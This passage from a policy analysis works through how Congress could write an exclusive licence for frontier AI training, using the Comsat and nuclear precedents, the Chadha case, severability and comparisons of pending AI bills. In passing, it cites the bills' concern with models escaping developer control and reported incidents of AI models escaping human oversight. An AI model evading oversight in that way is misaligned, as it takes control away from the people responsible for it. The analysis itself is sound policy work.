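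| Wording | Guidance for the regulator | Likely result in court | Main practical risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open power | Almost none, unless other sections supply it | Uncertain; the court may read it narrowly or strike it down | A new administration opens the licence to its allies |
| Optional opening | Clear on whom to keep out, but not on whom to admit | Probably valid | The regulator admits one qualified company and refuses another |
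| Required opening | Clear on both | Very likely valid | The regulator avoids making the finding |

Like the "public interest" version of Statute B, an open-ended power to open the licence to others is somewhat safer if the rest of the statute declares a purpose, and safer still if it sets detailed conditions for the developer's own licence. But Congress would gain little from taking the risk, since it could instead list the conditions under which the regulator may do so.

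### How two earlier monopolies ended

Comsat, a satellite communications company that Congress authorized in 1962, had a privileged position much like the international developer's. It became the American participant in Intelsat, an international organization that owned and ran a satellite network. American telephone companies and broadcasters had to buy Intelsat capacity through Comsat.

The 1962 Act allowed competing satellite systems if they were "required in the national interest". President Ronald Reagan determined in 1984 that they were, and the FCC began authorizing private competitors the following year. The executive could end Intelsat's dominance of international satellite links from the United States without a new statute because Congress had already provided for competing systems, though in very loose terms.

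Comsat's control over access to Intelsat lasted longer, and the 1962 Act had no similar clause for ending it. The FCC refused to open access in 1984, but in September 1999 it decided that American companies could buy capacity directly from Intelsat. Comsat argued that the Act gave it an exclusive right that only Congress could take away, while the FCC held that the Act did not rule out direct access. Congress settled the matter in March 2000 with the ORBIT Act, which allowed direct access and pressed Intelsat to privatize.

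If Congress passed Statute A without a clause letting the regulator open the licence to others, the regulator could not safely copy what the FCC did in 1999. An AI regulator could not hope for the *Chevron* deference that was still possible then. It would also be overriding plainer words than the FCC faced, because under Statute A "only" the international developer may apply.

Opening Intelsat was also easier diplomatically, since Intelsat already sold capacity directly to customers in many other countries. An agreement on frontier training might require every member to keep the ban on everyone except the developer. If so, the United States would have to renegotiate the agreement or break it when the regulator admitted an American company. The simplest solution would be to put the same conditions for opening the licence in both the agreement and the statute.

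Congress itself ended the government's monopoly on nuclear energy, in stages. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the country's fissionable material (which can fuel a reactor or a bomb) and, apart from small research facilities, every plant that could produce it. Nuclear power stations produce plutonium, which is fissionable, so private companies could not own them.

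The 1946 Act let the Commission license some uses of atomic energy, but only after it had reported to Congress and Congress had been in session for 90 more days. The Commission had no power to let a company own a power reactor. Congress changed that with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which allowed private companies to build and own reactors under licence. The government still owned the fuel until Congress ended that part of the monopoly in 1964.

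The 1954 Act also contained a trigger much like the one in Statute C. The Commission could issue commercial licences for a type of reactor once it found in writing that the type was "sufficiently developed to be of practical value". Commercial licences also required a review of their effects on competition. For years the Commission declined to make the finding and instead licensed large power stations under a section meant for research and development. A group of North Carolina cities challenged the practice, but the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it in *Cities of Statesville v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1969). Congress dropped the requirement for a finding in 1970.

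A law that requires the regulator to open the licence to others could fail in the same way. Even if the law says the regulator "shall" license qualified applicants, that duty applies only once the regulator finds that an applicant meets the conditions, and a regulator that preferred the monopoly could keep asking for more tests. Courts can order an agency to stop delaying, but they usually allow more time when the subject is technical. Congress could make delay harder by requiring the regulator to decide each application within a year and give reasons for any refusal.

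### Can Congress keep a veto?

Members of Congress who were nervous about Statute C might want to let the regulator decide but reserve the right to overrule it:

> An admission shall have no effect if either house of Congress passes a resolution against it within 60 days.

The Supreme Court ruled out such clauses in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Jagdish Chadha had come to the United States as a student and stayed after his visa expired. An immigration judge allowed him to remain because deportation would cause him extreme hardship. The law let either house of Congress reverse such decisions, and in 1975 the House of Representatives voted to reverse Chadha's.

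The Court held that the vote was unconstitutional. The House had made law by changing Chadha's legal rights, and the Constitution requires both houses to pass the same text and send it to the President before it becomes law. Justice Byron White objected in dissent that the decision would invalidate similar provisions in nearly 200 statutes. He thought the veto was a sensible way for Congress to supervise the broad powers it had to delegate. Two weeks later, the Court applied the decision to agency rules and to vetoes that needed a vote of both houses. A resolution against admitting an AI company would be unconstitutional for the same reason, because it would take away the company's right to apply.

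Including the veto anyway could leave Congress worse off. In *Chadha*, the Court struck down the veto but kept the executive's power to suspend deportations. If it did the same with Statute C, the regulator could open the licence with no check from Congress. A cautious drafter who insisted on a veto would add a clause ending the power to admit others if a court strikes the veto down.

Congress has three lawful alternatives. One is a *waiting period*, as in the 1946 Act, which gives Congress time to pass a law blocking the regulator's decision to open the licence before that decision takes effect. A general statute, the Congressional Review Act of 1996, already delays most major rules for at least 60 days and gives Congress a faster procedure for rejecting them. If Congress rejects a rule, the agency may not issue one that is substantially the same unless a new law allows it.

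But the President could veto the rejection, the same obstacle Capozzi described for repealing an agency's powers. The Line Item Veto Act had a similar procedure. The Supreme Court noted in *Clinton* that the President had cancelled at least 82 items under the Act by early 1998. Congress had passed only one law to undo any of the cancellations, and had to override a veto to do it.

An *expiry date* puts the burden on those who want the opening to continue. The regulator might admit a company for three years, after which its eligibility would lapse unless Congress extended it. The temporary drug bans in *Touby* also had a time limit, although the Attorney General could make them permanent without going back to Congress. Congress could also make the monopoly itself expire after, say, ten years unless Congress renewed it, and the regulator would not have to decide anything.

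The strongest check is *approval by a new statute*. The regulator would investigate and recommend opening the licence to others, but the licence would not open until Congress passed a new act. This removes nearly all the nondelegation risk, because Congress would make the decision. It also makes Statute C little different from Statute A, which Congress can amend at any time. Congress could commit to a prompt vote, but each house controls its own procedure and could later change the timetable.

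For a drafter who wants the regulator to have real power, the best combination is probably a required opening with a waiting period:

> (a) Except as this section provides, only the international developer may apply for a licence.
>
> (b) Beginning five years after this Act takes effect, the regulator shall by rule admit every applicant it finds to meet the conditions in section 5. It shall decide each request within one year.
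>
> (c) The regulator shall send each such rule to Congress. The rule shall take effect once Congress has been in session for 90 days after receiving it.

An expiry date would give Congress more control, but it might also make opening the licence to others useless. Few companies would spend billions of dollars on a data centre if their right to train frontier models in it could lapse after three years because Congress failed to vote.

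## How do the AI bills before Congress share out power, and what would an exclusive licence need beyond them?

None of the main AI bills in Congress would give anyone an exclusive right to train frontier AI. They regulate how companies build, test and release models, and any company that meets their conditions may continue. But they show how much power some members of Congress would now give a regulator, and the drafter of an exclusive licence could borrow some of their wording.

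*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. A fourth text, which Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, became public in October 2026.

### The FRONTIER Act

Rep. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four other members on July 23, 2026, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

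The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest duties fall on companies that, over three years, have taken in more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI. These companies must hire an independent verifier to judge whether their precautions reach "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one of several listed ways, to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The listed ways include helping someone make a weapon and escaping its developer's control.

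The July bill requires licences for verifiers, not developers. The regulator may license only verifiers that are independent of the AI industry, and must revoke a licence if it finds, for example, that new technology has made the verifier's methods obsolete. The weak point is the balancing test, because the bill leaves private organizations to make much of the judgment about how many new medicines would justify a given risk of mass death.

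The Commerce Secretary could also suspend or limit a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, according to a summary by PolicyRisk. FAI, a think tank that supports the bill, says this power covers development as well as deployment, so it could stop a training run. But it would apply only to the dangerous model, so a competitor with a safer one could continue. Hashim and colleagues call the revised bill the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

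### The MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts

Sen. Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, 2026, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. It would require a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues call this a full licensing regime and say it would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. Like FRONTIER, the bill relies on independent organizations for testing.

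MONITOR comes closest to the four model statutes because it requires a company to get permission in advance. But the permission is for releasing a model after it has been trained, which is too late according to the MAGIC paper.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and the only one of the three bills with a Republican sponsor. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards. The Commerce Secretary could block the release of an unacceptably dangerous model. The Secretary would also have emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026).

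SAFE would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on the inputs to development. CAISI could also require "specified levels of meaningful human oversight", which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

CAISI's power is fairly mild if companies propose their own bounds and it only checks that they keep to them. If it can set a limit on computing power, it could stop frontier training altogether. Even then, it would have no clear authority to stop every American company while exempting an international developer. A court would want clearer statutory language before it accepted that a power to slow an industry included a power to choose the only developer allowed to operate in it.

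### Anthropic's draft

Anthropic's draft sets a similar standard to FRONTIER's but gives the decision to someone else. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's controls.

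The Commerce Department would have to prove this to a federal judge. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, reports that the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the outside evaluators. That would limit deference more than *Loper Bright*, which left courts free to defer to agencies on facts. The judge would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

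| | When a company may release a model | Who tests it | Who can block it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Unless the government blocks it | Licensed independent verifiers | Commerce Department |
| MONITOR | Once it has approval | Independent verifiers | Commerce Department |
| SAFE | If it meets government standards | Government evaluators | Commerce Secretary |
| Anthropic's draft | Unless a court blocks it | Evaluators that certify themselves | A federal court |

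### The argument over agency power

Hashim reads Anthropic's draft as an attempt to get protection from a "capricious executive branch" that has targeted the company. That fear is reasonable, because the Commerce Department had already restricted two of Anthropic's models, and since *Slaughter* a President can dismiss the head of almost any regulator for refusing to act against a company. Judges are harder to pressure than regulators, but they are also slower and less likely to understand the technology.

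The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, reviewed the long discussion draft that preceded FRONTIER and singled out its implications for free expression for closer study. Narrowing the regulator's discretion would not address that concern.

Supporters of a stronger regulator reply that the alternative is to let companies write their own rules. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), groups including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute asked Senate leaders to "empower the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards. They cited incidents that summer in which AI models escaped human oversight, and argued that voluntary transparency lets companies decide how much to disclose.

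If Congress named the holder of an exclusive licence, the regulator would have fewer chances to reward friends or punish enemies than under MONITOR or SAFE. But the law would be far harsher, because a company could no longer satisfy it by building a safer model.

### Drafting the exclusive licence

The following draft brings together the repairs to Statutes A, C and D and adds what the current bills lack.

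> **1.** (a) No person may conduct frontier training in the United States without a licence from the regulator.
>
> (b) Except as section 4 provides, only the international developer may apply. The regulator shall refuse every other applicant, even one whose frontier training would be safe.
>
> (c) "International developer" means the body created by [agreement], as the agreement stood on [date]. Its licence covers contractors that train models under its control.
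>
> (d) No state may forbid training that the licence allows.
>
> (e) The regulator may ask a federal court to stop unlicensed frontier training.

The words "even one whose frontier training would be safe" show that Congress wanted a monopoly and not just a high standard, and "shall" leaves the regulator no choice.

Paragraph (d) departs from the three congressional bills, none of which would override stronger state laws. Leaving those laws in place works when there are many developers, but if only one body could lawfully train frontier models, the state where it had its data centre could shut down the whole American part of the project.

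Paragraph (e) is there because fines may not be enough. The July version of FRONTIER caps civil penalties at $1 million per violation per day (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026). A single violation would therefore cost up to $365 million a year, which a company spending billions on AI might pay to stay ahead.

> **2.** (a) "Frontier training" means training a model with more than [number] operations. The total includes all training of that model by the same company and its affiliates after this Act takes effect.
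>
> (b) The regulator shall test models at least every six months. If the tests show that a model trained with fewer operations could help cause mass casualties, the regulator shall by rule lower the figure far enough to cover such models, but never below [number].

The July version of FRONTIER counts the original training and any later fine-tuning together, which prevents a company from splitting one large run into ten smaller ones. This rule does little harm in a disclosure law, because the main duties apply only to large companies, but in a ban it would also cover small businesses that fine-tune a large model. Paragraph (a) therefore leaves out training that someone else did. Unrelated companies could then take turns training the same model, so Congress should also let the regulator define "affiliates".

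FRONTIER's July text lets the regulator raise its computing threshold but not lower it, even though the regulator must consider, among other factors, that algorithms are becoming more efficient. This rule protects small companies from new paperwork, but an exclusive licence would need a threshold that can also fall, because more efficient algorithms let developers train equally capable models with less computing.

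Congress could define frontier AI by what it can do instead of by a number. A bill from the Office of Sen. Warner (2026) covers models with "high levels of performance at tasks that pose a serious risk" to security, the economy or public health. This definition would not go out of date as quickly, but it is better suited to finished models, because a company would not know before starting a training run whether the run would be a crime. Section 2 therefore uses a number for the ban and makes dangerous abilities the reason for changing that number.

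> **3.** (a) The international developer's council may recommend a new figure under section 2. The recommendation has no legal effect unless the regulator adopts it by rule.
>
> (b) The regulator shall make its own judgment and may adopt, change or reject the recommendation. Until it acts, the existing figure applies.
>
> (c) The President shall appoint the head of the regulator with the consent of the Senate, and may remove that person at will.

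Paragraph (c) matters because someone has to turn a foreign recommendation into American law. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that a single line in the July bill's definitions creates the bill's main official, whom the Commerce Secretary appoints. The Constitution lets department heads appoint lesser officials if Congress agrees. Requiring Senate confirmation for an official with this much power would remove one possible ground for a lawsuit.

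> **4.** (a) Beginning five years after this Act takes effect, the regulator shall by rule admit every applicant that it finds:
>
> (i) kept its models secure when government testers tried for 60 days to steal them;
>
> (ii) can halt any training run within [number] minutes of an order; and
>
> (iii) has agreed to stop training whenever any licensee reports a danger listed in this Act.
>
> (b) The regulator shall decide each application within one year. A rule admitting an applicant shall take effect once Congress has been in session for 90 days after receiving it.
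>
> (c) The regulator shall end the eligibility of any company that no longer meets these conditions.

Condition (iii) addresses the fear of a race between secure developers. It requires each applicant to accept a legal duty instead of signing a contract with the other licensees, because the international developer could keep every competitor out by refusing to sign. Congress should put the same duty in the international developer's own licence. Paragraph (c) follows FRONTIER's rules for verifiers, under which some findings require the regulator to revoke a licence.

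### If a court strikes out one clause

*Severability* is the question of whether the rest of a statute survives when a court finds part of it invalid. Suppose that in the seventh year the regulator admits an American company under section 4, the international developer sues, and a court holds that section 4 gives the regulator too much power. The company loses its place, but the court must still decide whether the monopoly survives.

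If the Act is silent, the monopoly would probably remain. In *Barr v. American Association of Political Consultants* (2020), the Supreme Court considered a 1991 ban on automated calls to mobile phones. Congress had added an exception in 2015 for calls collecting debts owed to the government. Political groups argued that the exception violated the First Amendment and wanted the whole ban struck down so that they could make calls too. The Court agreed that the exception was unconstitutional but removed only the exception, so the ban then applied to everyone. Section 4 is also an exception to a ban. However, the ban on calls had worked without its exception for more than 20 years, while Congress might never have agreed to a monopoly without section 4.

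Congress could choose among several results, all of which would last only until it passed another act.

| If section 4 falls | Who may conduct frontier training | Who would benefit from suing |
|---|---|---|
| The exclusive licence remains | The international developer | The international developer |
| The exclusive licence lapses but the ban remains | Nobody | No developer |
| The exclusive licence and the ban both lapse | Everyone | Excluded companies |
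| The exclusive licence remains for three years, then lapses | The international developer, then nobody | The international developer, briefly |

The last option gives Congress time to respond without rewarding the developer with a permanent monopoly:

> **5.** (a) If a court holds any provision of this Act invalid, the rest shall remain in force.
>
> (b) If the invalid provision is section 4, the international developer's licence shall end three years after the judgment becomes final, unless Congress renews it. The ban in section 1(a) shall continue.

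Other parts of the draft are easier to separate. If a court strikes down the power to lower the threshold, the figure in the statute still applies. If it strikes down section 3, the council loses its formal role, but the regulator can still act on its own tests. Courts usually follow a severability clause, but they treat it as strong evidence of what Congress wanted, not as an absolute command.

### The price of precision

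A precise statute is easier to defend in court, but it can quickly go out of date. Suppose Congress sets the licensing threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and each year better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given ability. Three years later, a company could train an equally capable model without a licence, using 1.25 × 10²⁵ operations, an eighth of the threshold.

Congress could write a schedule that halves the threshold each year, but the schedule would work only if Congress correctly predicted how fast algorithms improve. If they improved twice as fast as expected, so that the computing power needed fell by three quarters a year, the threshold would be eight times too high after three years.

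Amending the statute would probably take too long. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported in September that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a Senate vote on three AI bills. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* notes that FRONTIER took only seven weeks to go from a discussion draft to a formal bill. But its sponsor was still revising it more than four months later.

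This is why many supporters of regulation want Congress to leave the details open. Andrew Freedman, who heads Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, argues that writing "the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". Hashim makes a similar complaint about Anthropic's draft, which would never let the Commerce Department set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model. Because the draft would also override many state laws, only Congress could strengthen the rules.

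Giving the job to an agency does not guarantee speed. FRONTIER's July text requires a review of the thresholds only once every two years, and a change could take effect no sooner than 180 days after publication. If the computing power needed halved every year, it could fall to less than a fifth of its original level over those roughly two and a half years. Most of SAFE's measures would take 18 months to come into force.

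The best compromise is for Congress to fix in statute what changes slowly and leave room to adjust what changes fast. The statute should name the international developer and give the reason for its monopoly. The threshold number of operations has to change, so section 2 requires the regulator to lower it and specifies when. If Congress sets the minimum threshold in that section too high, the regulator will eventually reach it and have to leave dangerous training unlicensed until Congress acts.
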